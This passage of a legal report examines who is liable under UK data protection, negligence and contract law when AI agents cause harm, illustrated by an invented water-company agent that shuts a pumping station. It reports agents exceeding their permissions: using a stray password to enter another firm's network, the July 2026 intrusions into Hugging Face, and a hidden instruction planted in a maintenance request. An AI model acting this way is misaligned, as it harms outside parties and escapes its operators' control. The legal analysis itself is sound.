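An agent can also harm people by using their data to make decisions about them. Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

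They cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and are made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the example of a system that freezes a bank account over suspected fraud. Recommending a television programme would not normally count, nor would applying a simple rule that a person has already set, such as rejecting a type of payment card the business does not accept. That last exclusion often won't apply to agents, because businesses buy them to make judgements that a simple rule can't.

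Under the ICO's standard for human involvement, the reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome, enough training to understand the system's limits, and the relevant information about the person affected. They must review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks do not count, and neither does designing the system.

On this reading, a human on the loop will usually not be enough, because someone who watches an agent freeze accounts and occasionally reverses a freeze steps in too late. A human in the loop might be enough, but not if that person approves 300 freezes a night without reading them. The business then has to treat the decisions as solely automated and meet all the duties that follow. This is one of the few rules that hold the company, rather than the reviewer, responsible for token review.

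Agents also spread a decision over many steps. Legal 500 reports that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, because human input at one step may not make the outcome a human decision. For example, if a recruitment agent reads 100 applications and passes five to a manager, the other 95 applicants have still had a solely automated rejection, even if the manager interviews all five carefully.

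A business that makes such decisions must tell people about them, let them give their views, provide a human review if they ask, and let them contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says a business must respond to a request within a month, or up to three months in complex cases. The business must also explain the particular decision, which it can hardly do unless the agent's logs show what the agent took into account. The controller has these duties even if it bought the agent from someone else.

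The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The business then needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or permitted by law.

The ICO (2026) consulted on this guidance from 31 March to 29 May. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version by the end of the year, followed by a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

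### The ICO's work on agents

The ICO has not yet published its promised guidance on agents. Its January report set out early thinking. On 8 October it opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. The 37-page call document explains the ICO's current reading of the law but is not binding (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). On 24 November Malcolm, an ICO executive director, said the guidance would appear in spring 2027 (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*). Malcolm also mentioned a letter from the DRCF to ministers about consumers' personal agents.

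The ICO's call contains 30 requests for evidence, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). Five concern accountability, and one of those is about what developers should tell deployers so that everyone knows who is the controller and who is the processor. The ICO is evidently sure that somebody is responsible, but is still working out how to divide the responsibility along a supply chain.

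The ICO is also looking into the incidents of July and August. It has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and has asked some developers' testing partners what risk assessments and safeguards they had. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The enquiries were still open in October and may produce the first official view on who the controller is when an agent takes strangers' data without being asked to.

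### New uses, long supply chains and memory

A controller may collect personal data only for a specific purpose and reuse it only for compatible ones. Agents make this difficult because they set some of their own intermediate goals. A maintenance agent might work out that customers' payment histories predict who will be at home, then use them to plan visits. Legal 500 reports the ICO's view that an agent's ability to spot a new use does not make that use compatible with the original purpose. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) points out that the same applies when an agent remembers information from one task and uses it in another.

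The 2025 Act gives organisations more freedom to reuse data, including for AI development, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. But somebody at the company still has to consider whether a new use is allowed, which they cannot do if they have not noticed it. Denying the agent access to the payment histories is much easier.

A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in a sub-processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must give notice of changes so that the controller can object. The processor must also pass on the same data protection obligations, and it stays liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them. These rules work well enough when a payroll company changes its hosting provider every few years. But an agent may pick an outside translation or search tool mid-task and send it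 a customer's letter within seconds, leaving no time for notice or objection. The practical answer is to restrict the agent to a fixed list of tools the controller has approved, which makes it less flexible.

People have a right to a copy of their personal data and, in many cases, to have it erased. An agent may have stored a customer's details in its notes, summaries of past conversations and logs, and may have added opinions, such as that the customer is likely to complain. All of this is personal data. When someone asks for a copy, a business has to make only a reasonable and proportionate search, but both the business and its suppliers need to know where the agent stores personal data.

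Erasure can conflict with good security, since the NCSC wants logs that nobody can alter. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as when a business needs the data for a legal claim, but these will not justify keeping every transcript forever. Recording customers by reference number and deleting old logs on a schedule would help. Removing data is far harder if a vendor has already trained a model on it. The ICO accepts that current training practices make compliance technically difficult and has raised this with the government. None of the six themes in its October call is specifically about access or erasure, so businesses may still have to work much of this out themselves after the spring guidance.

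### The water company's customer records

Suppose that on the night of the shutdown the water company's agent also tidied the customer records and wrongly removed 400 customers from the list of people who need extra help when the supply fails. Some of them use dialysis machines at home. When the company sends out bottled water in the morning, it misses the customers who were removed.

The water company is the controller, so it would have to report the breach to the ICO within 72 hours of discovering it and tell the customers affected. It would also have to notify the Drinking Water Inspectorate of the loss of supply.

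The integrator is probably a processor if it hosts or maintains the agent, and it would have to justify the permissions it designed. The ICO is less likely to treat it as a controller because the company accepted those permissions. If the integrator had installed the agent and left without handling any customer data, it might be neither a processor nor a controller, and the ICO would have little power over it. The vendor is a sub-processor if the records pass through its servers, and also a controller if it trains its models on them.

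The rules on automated decisions would probably not apply if the agent mistook the 400 entries for duplicates, but they would apply if it had judged from water use that those customers no longer needed help. That would be a significant decision based on health data, and the company would very probably have had no lawful ground for leaving it to an agent.

The 400 customers could claim compensation for the harm and distress that losing their records caused. The businesses that closed when the pumps stopped could not use data protection law to recover their lost trade, because that loss had nothing to do with personal data.

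## Who pays under English private law

The laws covered so far don't compensate the businesses that closed when the pumps stopped. To recover their losses, they have to sue under private law, usually for breach of contract or negligence.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published a legal statement on how such claims would work when AI causes the harm. The UKJT concluded that English law can already deal with most of them. Careless users of AI and the developers of specialised tools are the most likely to pay, and the developers of general-purpose models are less exposed. But a business that lost trade without suffering physical damage would probably recover nothing from any of them, because negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss, whether or not AI is involved.

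### The UKJT's legal statement

The UKJT is a government-backed panel of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales. Six lawyers, led by the barrister Matthew Lavy KC, drafted the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* in consultation with a wider group of practitioners and academics. A draft came out in January 2026 and the final version on 7 July.

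The 130-page statement describes the law as it stands, and Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be. No court has to follow it, and the UKJT warns readers not to rely on it in particular circumstances, according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). It will probably still be influential. Judges have directly adopted the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026) points out.

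The statement covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. Whittaker, a member of the expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it leaves out data protection, intellectual property, the use of AI by public authorities and contracts that AI systems form. The statement also does not cover Scotland, which has its own law of delict. Scots and English law treat negligence similarly, and the most famous negligence case in both, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), was Scottish, but a Scottish court would start from Scottish authorities.

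The UKJT defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement* explains that "autonomous" means able to generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. As a result, the link between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning in between is opaque, and the user has limited control over the output. The water company's scheduling agent is AI under this definition, but a timer that starts a pump at 2 a.m. is not.

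The definition also covers chatbots that only write text, so the statement is about much more than agents, and this affects some of its advice. The UKJT thinks a professional who fails to check an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent. That makes sense for a draft letter, but a command to a pump may start causing harm before anyone can check it.

### A negligence claim by a business customer

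The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes between the companies in an AI supply chain. Someone outside the chain has no contract to rely on and will usually have to prove negligence.

Suppose a dye works gets its water through the closed pumping station. Businesses in England buy water from separate retailers, so the dye works has no contract with the water company. It has none with the integrator or the vendor either. The supply fails during the night, ruining £5,000 worth of the dye works' cloth in the vats. The dye works then stays closed all day and loses £45,000 of profit on other orders.

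#### Duty of care

The dye works first has to show that the company it is suing owed it a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm it. Courts extend this duty gradually by comparing each new case with earlier ones.

The claim against the water company is the most straightforward. The company can foresee that cutting off a factory's water without warning may spoil what the factory is making. It might argue that Parliament has already set its obligations to customers, including fixed payments for some interruptions, and that a court should not add to them. Arguing that software made the decision would help it little. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UKJT's example of a radiologist, who owes a patient the same duty whether or not AI helps read the scan.

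The UKJT thinks the developer of a tool designed for a narrow purpose may owe a duty if the developer knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that users would find hard to detect. This could apply to an integrator that builds an agent just to run pumps overnight, when few people are watching.

The integrator may also be more likely to owe a duty if it has sent out software updates to deal with risks. The UKJT bases this on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that software developers owed duties to cryptocurrency owners because they controlled the updates. A&O Shearman finds the point surprising, since it could discourage developers from fixing faults. But the firm thinks developers have a stronger incentive to fix them, because a developer that leaves a known fault alone is more likely to harm someone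 and to breach any duty it already owes.

The duty is hardest to establish against the vendor, which trained a general-purpose model and had never heard of the pumping station.

#### Breach

The dye works then has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable organisation in its position would have. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) lists the questions a court will often have to examine: which AI the defendant tested and deployed, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether using AI at all was reasonable. The last question is difficult for the water company, because a simpler program could probably have scheduled the maintenance.

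Courts are likely to judge conduct against industry guidance and expert evidence, which gives the NCSC's voluntary advice some legal force. The dye works could cite the May 2026 recommendation that a person should approve high-impact actions. A court would judge the water company by what it should have known at the time, so the same shutdown in 2024 would have been easier to excuse.

A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. In a system that learns from data, nobody wrote the rule that led to the error, so the court would look at what data the developer used and how it tested the results. The dye works can avoid much of this difficulty by arguing that the water company gave software the power to close a station without requiring approval or setting a minimum in the pump controls. For that argument, it does not need to prove that anyone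 could have predicted why the model chose that night.

The standard of care will also change as AI improves. The UKJT suggests that professionals could be negligent for not using AI, for example if a radiologist ignores an affordable and highly effective tool for finding tumours. It does not extend this to water companies, but a customer might try the same argument if agents became much better than people at detecting burst mains.

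#### Factual causation

The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. The dye works can easily meet this test if the carelessness was giving the agent permission to close the station, because the agent could not have stopped the pumps without it. Showing that a flaw in the model's training caused the decision would be much harder, because it may be impossible to trace how the training led to the action.

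The UKJT suggests several ways to deal with gaps in the evidence. One is that if the defendant should have kept records and did not, a court may treat the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically, as the Court of Appeal did in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). An operator that saves money by not logging its agent's actions could therefore weaken its defence.

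Experts could also rerun the agent with different inputs or safeguards. For example, when AISI replayed its July incident, adding an instruction not to attack usually stopped the model. A civil court has to decide only what was more likely than not, so a similar result could be enough to show that a plain prohibition would have prevented the harm.

This kind of experiment requires the same model, though, which the vendor may have withdrawn or changed by the time of trial. For this reason, METR could not question the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to consider early what evidence exists and how to preserve it, including audit logs and records of testing. A claimant would be wise to ask for the version of the model as well.

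Some cases involve several careless parties. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the UKJT's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. A court may hold each responsible for having "materially contributed" to the damage. This approach would be most useful where many agents each add a little to the harm and removing any one would have made no difference. The dye works would probably not need it, because the integrator's design and the water company's acceptance of it were each necessary for the shutdown.

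In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords held that each employer could be liable for materially increasing a worker's risk of cancer, even though scientists could not tell whose asbestos had caused it. The UKJT thinks courts might adapt this approach for opaque AI, but courts have so far kept it to personal injury, so it may not help a business claiming for a spoiled order.

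#### Lost trade

Even if the dye works proves all of this, it will probably recover only a small part of its loss. English law generally does not compensate "pure economic loss", which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. In *Spartan Steel & Alloys v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The Court of Appeal allowed the factory to recover £768 for the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not £1,767 for work it could not do while the power was off.

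The dye works is in almost the same position. It could claim for the ruined cloth and the profit on it, but not for the £45,000 it lost by closing. A café that closed for the day but had no spoiled stock would get nothing. The courts' main reason is that one careless act can interrupt thousands of businesses, and the total liability could be out of all proportion to the fault.

The main exception requires a "special relationship", in which the defendant has assumed responsibility to the claimant. According to *Can AI be sued?*, Bristows' discussion of the draft, this exception will mostly help clients of professionals and people who rely on statements in AI cases. A company that supplies water to a district probably does not have such a relationship with every business there.

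### Acts that nobody ordered

A defendant might argue that the AI agent's own decision caused the harm. Under English law, a later event can break the chain of causation between a careless act and a loss, and a free and deliberate decision by another adult often does. If courts treated an AI agent's decisions the same way, developers and deployers would be less likely to be liable for more autonomous agents.

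The UKJT rejects this and considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability depends largely on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

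Mandagere reports that the UKJT compares autonomous AI with a child, whose actions usually do not break the chain of causation even when they are deliberate. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), for example, a small boy wandered out of a nursery school onto a road, and a lorry driver died trying to avoid him. The council was liable, partly because it could not explain how a child that young could get out. An operator may likewise be liable if it cannot explain how its agent reached somebody else's network.

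The comparison with a young child is limited, because courts expect more of children as they grow up, and a very capable agent may seem more like an adult than a four-year-old. However, the victim cannot sue an agent as they could an adult who broke the chain of causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) identifies this as the policy problem, since treating the agent's decision as independent could leave nobody legally responsible.

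The UKJT uses "highly likely" when discussing causation, so a claimant must still prove a duty and a breach. "And/or" also leaves open how the developer and the deployer should share the cost. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT accepts that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing law.

For the pumping station, the question is whether the water company could have foreseen an act of this kind, and it almost certainly could. The agent had permission to stop pumps, stopping them would further its goal, and the cyber agencies had warned publicly about agents that pursue goals too literally. The company did not have to foresee the date or the model's reasoning.

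### Criminals and general-purpose models

Suppose a criminal hid an instruction in a maintenance request and the agent obeyed it by closing the station. The UKJT thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for misuse by a "bad actor", unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company had the power to prevent the misuse and should have done so. It compares the company to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some people will use its knives to hurt others but is generally not liable when they do.

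| Company | The agent closes the station by itself | A criminal tricks the agent into closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Water company | Probably liable for the ruined cloth, because it gave the agent this power and took few precautions | Possibly liable, if it could have prevented the trick and should have |
| Integrator | Probably liable if its design was careless, because it built the agent to control pumps | Possibly liable, especially if it built no defence against hidden instructions |
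| Vendor | Less likely to be liable, unless it could foresee this use of its model | Unlikely to be liable, unless the model was obviously dangerous |

The water company can therefore defend a negligence claim more easily if an attacker was involved, but its position under the ETSI standard is worse, because that standard is mainly about resisting attacks. The difference may be small in practice. Hidden instructions are a well-known way to attack agents, so a company that did nothing about them would struggle to argue that it could not have prevented the misuse.

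Developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability because they can rarely foresee every use. One customer might use a model to write birthday messages and another might use it to control pumps. The UKJT thinks a model's developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses, or for uses that someone further down the supply chain did not test enough. English courts are also reluctant to impose duties towards an unlimited class of people. Even if a developer does owe a duty, it may be able to show that it took reasonable care if it has built extensive safeguards.

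This protection depends on what the developer knows and says. If the vendor had advertised its model for controlling utilities, it would struggle to argue that use in a pumping station was unforeseeable. The UKJT also accepts that the developer of a general model may owe a duty when both the use and the harm are foreseeable. Mandagere links this to *Raine v OpenAI*, a pending Californian case in which the claimants argue that OpenAI should have protected vulnerable users of ChatGPT.

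A&O Shearman doubts the knife analogy, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. A vendor that hosts a model can also often see how customers are using it and cut them off, whereas a knife manufacturer loses control of a knife once it is sold. The vendor therefore has some power to prevent misuse, which the UKJT treats as a reason for liability. The UKJT accepts that a developer could in principle be liable for creating a "source of danger", but expects such cases to be rare. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal allowed a similar argument to proceed against a shipbroker that had sold a ship likely to end up in a dangerous breaking yard.

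### Whether the July incidents change what is foreseeable

In an earlier example, the water company's agent found an old password and used it to enter an electricity supplier's private system. The supplier might sue the water company for the cost of repairing its systems. Before July 2026, the water company could have argued fairly convincingly that nobody expects a maintenance agent to do that.

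UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) applies English negligence law to the Hugging Face intrusion as if OpenAI and Hugging Face were both British. It suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent the first time if the weakness in its software was not reasonably evident, but that later escapes will be harder to excuse. This may be too lenient even about the first escape, because OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion began.

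American lawyers make the same point about their own law. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" (The Straits Times, *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*), and a claimant's lawyer would quote that phrase in court.

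But the July incidents do not make every harm by an agent foreseeable, because the agents were taking part in cyber security tests with safeguards removed. The incidents also probably increase developers' exposure more than deployers'. A developer has detailed results for its own models and knows how often they attack outsiders in simulations, while a small business that buys an agent to process invoices may have seen only the headlines. Deployers' exposure has changed most clearly for smaller acts, such as an agent using a password it was never meant to have, because the NCSC has now explained how to prevent them.

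Foreseeability also affects how much care a defendant has to take. Courts weigh the chance and seriousness of harm against the cost of avoiding it. Keeping an invoicing agent off most of the internet costs little, so a court could expect a business to do it even if the risk was small.

A company that publishes an honest account of its agent's misbehaviour gives evidence to future claimants, some of whom may sue that company. This could discourage voluntary disclosure, but a company that stays silent is less protected than it may seem, because the test includes what a defendant should have known, and parties to English litigation normally have to disclose relevant documents.

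The victim of an intrusion might have claims other than negligence. UK Human Rights Blog discusses trespass to goods, for which the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable in 2026 after it had infected a critic's phones with spyware. That intrusion was deliberate, and no court has yet decided whether an unintended one by an agent would count as trespass. The blog also discusses *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner was liable without fault when water from his reservoir flooded a mine. An escaped agent fits one judge's description of something "likely to do mischief", but later courts have confined the rule to escapes from land. According to the blog, they are unlikely to extend it while negligence covers most of the reported incidents.

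### Whether an agent is like an employee

If a night engineer at the water company carelessly closed the station, the company would be vicariously liable for the engineer's negligence, even if it had chosen, trained and supervised the engineer well. Applying the same rule to AI agents would be very useful, because victims would not have to show that anyone was at fault in deciding to deploy one.

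*You're Only Liable Twice*, a 2025 article in Technology's Legal Edge, argues that the reasons for treating people and machines differently are growing weaker, so a court might hold the deployer of an AI agent vicariously liable for it, as an employer is for an employee. Courts already apply vicarious liability to relationships "akin to employment", as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*.

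Mackey, in *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, takes the opposite view. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another person committed, so if no person committed the wrong, the employer is not vicariously liable.

The UKJT agrees with Mackey's reading of the law. An AI system cannot owe a duty of care, so it cannot breach one, and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, such as an engineer who gives an agent a dangerous goal. This is the better view of the current law. *BXB* widened the kinds of relationship that can give rise to vicarious liability, but the case still concerned a wrong by a human.

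Oddly, a company that replaces a careless engineer with an equally unreliable agent may reduce its liability, because the victim has to prove that the company itself was at fault. The victim will often be able to prove this, since somebody chose the agent's permissions. But if those choices were reasonable and the agent still caused harm, the victim would not receive the compensation they would have received if the careless engineer had caused it.

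#### Duties an organisation cannot hand over

Non-delegable duties fill a small part of this gap. An organisation that owes such a duty can have someone else do the work but remains liable if they do it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority's duty to its pupils could extend to the contractor's negligence.

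The UKJT added these duties to its final statement. In its main example, an NHS Trust buys a diagnostic tool from a developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The Trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, even if the Trust took every reasonable step. It could, however, seek a contribution from the developer.

The law is less clear if the developer was careful too. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the UKJT's view that an organisation with a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. But *Woodland* required negligence by whoever performed the delegated work, and an AI tool cannot be negligent. To hold the organisation liable, a court would have to find that someone in the supply chain was negligent or extend *Woodland* to cases where nobody was.

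These duties are also rare, and mostly protect employees and people in somebody else's care, such as patients, pupils and prisoners. The dye works would not qualify, but an engineer at the water company might if the agent restarted a pump the engineer was repairing, because an employer must provide a safe system of work.

### Statements by chatbots

Suppose the water company's chatbot also tells the dye works at 7 a.m. that the supply will return by 9. The dye works calls in its staff and heats its vats, but the water does not come back until evening. The dye works might recover the wasted wages, even though they are pure economic loss, because a business can assume responsibility for the accuracy of its statements. Its claim over the wrong message could therefore be stronger than its claim over the loss of supply.

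The UKJT thinks a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statement as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. The model's developer is unlikely to count as the speaker. The company would be safer if it had clearly warned users that AI wrote the replies and nobody had checked them. Deceit is much harder to prove, because somebody at the company must have intended the falsehood or been reckless about it.

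There is no English decision on whether AI can make a statement on a company's behalf, so lawyers often cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved passengers and booked a flight after it wrongly said that he could claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

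DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German appeal court in Hamm has since also refused to treat a chatbot as a third party, in a case about a medical practice's website. Although neither decision binds an English court and *Moffatt* was a small claim, both suggest that blaming the chatbot is a poor defence. However, both concern what a company told its customers, which is easier to attribute to the company than an unexpected act against a stranger.

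### No judgment yet, and some victims without a remedy

No English or Scottish court appears to have ruled on who is liable for an AI agent's actions. Solicitors Journal found no case directly addressing the question in any common law country. The nearest English case, *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM* (2020), arose from an AI-powered investment strategy, but the judgment dealt only with procedure. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate, and looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but there may be no equivalent person for an agent that chooses its own steps. *Sheriff highlights legal dangers of misusing AI*, by Elder and Campbell, describes a 2026 judgment in which a Scottish sheriff criticised the misuse of AI, but the problem there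 was unverified legal material.

Critics doubt that the law is as ready as the UKJT suggests. Solicitors Journal questions what reasonable care can mean when the deployer cannot really predict the system's behaviour, and says that breach, causation and foreseeability may all be hard to prove when nobody can reverse-engineer an output. Lavy accepts that certainty about causation may have to wait for decided cases, but considers the gap more theoretical than real because courts have dealt with difficult causation before. Lavy also argues that, in practice, there is always a user who decided to deploy the AI.

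This is a good answer for the pumping station, where the careless decisions are easy to find and the model's reasoning hardly matters. It is weaker when the deployer followed all the guidance and the fault was in the model itself. The victim would then have to sue a distant developer, with little access to the evidence and no certainty that the developer owed them a duty of care. Such litigation is also expensive, and few people would risk it for a modest loss.

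Lavy concedes that there may be a liability gap where an AI causes harm even though its deployment was reasonable. Strict liability for defective products would not normally fill that gap, because it does not cover pure software. Without fault, the UKJT says, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the victim bears the loss. The Law Society's vice president, Brett Dixon, welcomed the statement but said that uncertainty remained about harm without evidence of negligence, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain*.

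The UKJT can fairly reply that this gap is not unique to AI, since English law has never compensated everyone who suffers an accident. But agents will widen the gap if they take over work from employees, because businesses have always had to pay for their employees' mistakes. The dye works has a different problem, because its £45,000 of lost trade would be just as hard to recover if a person had closed the station.

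## Contracts between vendor, integrator and deploying business

The dye works has to rely on negligence law because it has no contract with any of the companies behind the agent. The water company is better placed because it has a contract with the integrator, which has its own contract with the vendor. The terms of those two contracts will largely determine who pays the £4 million.

English law mostly lets businesses divide a loss between themselves as they like. They use warranties (promises about what a supplier will deliver), indemnities (promises to cover someone else's loss) and caps on the total a party can owe. But a contract binds only the parties to it. If the integrator and the water company agree to cap the integrator's liability at £400,000, the cap does not reduce what the dye works can claim from either of them in negligence. The dye works also cannot normally enforce the promises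 the two companies made to each other, which is why Solicitors Journal considers contract less useful to outside victims. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 allows the parties to give an outsider that right, but suppliers usually rule it out, as OpenAI does in its services agreement.

### What three vendors' standard terms provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and Microsoft's *For Online Services* set out the terms a business customer gets if it does not negotiate. The OpenAI column below also draws on the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, the 1 January 2026 version has the same cap.

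| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for an agent's actions | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer, for whatever agents do on its behalf | Customer, for the design and use of any agent it creates |
| Supervision | Customer decides where human review is appropriate | Customer sets limits and reviews the agent's actions | Customer designs its system to stay safe if the service fails |
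| Warranty | None about performance | Service will broadly match its documentation | Service level agreements for many services |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims, for certain products |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its inputs or certain breaches of the rules | Claims about its content, its applications or its breaches | Claims arising from high-risk use |
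| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Set in the customer's licensing agreement; none on the high-risk indemnity |

In the invented case, the integrator is the vendor's customer, so under terms like these it would be responsible for the agent's actions unless it passed that responsibility on to the water company.

OpenAI's terms are the most explicit about agents. The customer chooses an agent's access, authority and instructions, must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", and is responsible for any payments the agent makes. ConductAtlas recorded these terms as new on 30 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

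All three vendors will, under certain conditions, defend a customer against claims that the AI's output infringes copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI do not apply their liability caps to this promise. SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, found that in June Microsoft dropped Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, from its copyright commitment without announcing it. None of the three offers a similar indemnity if an agent makes a wrong payment or closes a pumping station.

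Microsoft's terms on "High-Risk Use" matter most for infrastructure. They cover any use in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. Controlling a pumping station very probably qualifies, given the risk of contamination. Microsoft allows such use at the customer's own risk. If a third party then sues Microsoft, the customer has to cover the cost, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. In October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud barred customers from using AI agents for high-risk activities. If running pumps counts as one, an integrator that built the water company's pump-control agent on Google's service would break its contract with Google.

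The liability caps are also less generous than they look, because the contracts exclude some kinds of loss. Anthropic excludes indirect losses, in which it includes lost profits, lost production, lost data and the cost of substitute goods or services. A water company that had to supply bottled water during an outage would therefore have trouble claiming the cost. OpenAI also excludes indirect losses, with exceptions that include gross negligence and breach of its own security measures.

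UK customers of both companies contract under Irish law and have to take most disputes to arbitration. Anthropic's arbitrations take place in Dublin. An integrator in Leeds with a £50,000 claim might spend more than that pursuing it.

### The integrator in the middle

The water company wants a promise that the agent will run its pumps safely. The integrator can't get that promise from the vendor, so it bears the risk of any assurance it gives. A&O Shearman calls this position the "squeezed middle". The integrator can try to limit its liability to customers, but if it doesn't succeed, for example because a customer is powerful enough to refuse, it pays the difference between what it owes the customer and what it can recover from the vendor.

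If the contract sets no standard for the integrator's work, the law in England, Wales and Northern Ireland implies a term that the integrator will use reasonable care and skill, and Scottish law has a similar rule. The term covers the work and not its result, so an integrator that tested the agent properly and chose sensible permissions would meet it even if the agent later closed the station. The integrator in the invented example would struggle to show that it met the term, given the permissions it chose.

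A customer can ask for a guaranteed result as well as reasonable care. In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), a contractor designed the foundations of an offshore wind farm in the Solway Firth to an international standard that turned out to contain a serious error, and the foundations began to fail. The Supreme Court held the contractor liable, although it had taken care and followed the standard, because the contract also required a design that would last 20 years. An integrator that promised the agent "will never reduce the number of running pumps below two" would likewise be liable if the agent did so, even if the integrator had taken care. The integrator could safely make that promise only if it enforced the minimum in the pump controls, so the water company has a good reason to ask for it.

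Large suppliers are moving in the other direction. Microsoft, which also does integration work, changed its default terms on 1 August, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026). It still promises that its consultants will work with professional care, but it now supplies the agents, code and designs they produce "as is", without a warranty, even when the customer has paid for them. If the consultants' work was careless, the customer has 90 days to complain, and Microsoft must redo it or refund the price. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) presents the revision partly as a clarification, which is fair for some of it because the terms already made customers solely responsible for testing and deploying what Microsoft delivered. But withdrawing the warranty on deliverables the customer has paid for is a real change. A customer can avoid it by negotiating a separate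 services agreement, and a water company buying an agent for its pumps should do so.

#### Acceptance tests

A software customer usually signs off a system once it passes a list of tests, after which it is harder to reject. This works if the same input always gives the same output. An agent can pass a test and then fail it with nothing changed, so the contract has to specify how many times to run each test and how many failures are acceptable.

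Rare but serious mistakes are hard to rule out through simulation. If the agent makes 300 schedule changes in simulation without a bad one, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials). At 300 changes a night, that would be three bad changes every night. To show with the same confidence that the agent makes no more than one bad change a year, the integrator would need about 330,000 clean trials, all of them realistic.

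Acceptance tests are a reasonable way to measure how well an agent schedules maintenance, but they are poor evidence that it will never close a station. To establish that, the parties should test the fixed limit in the pump controls, because it behaves the same way every time.

#### Changes to the model after delivery

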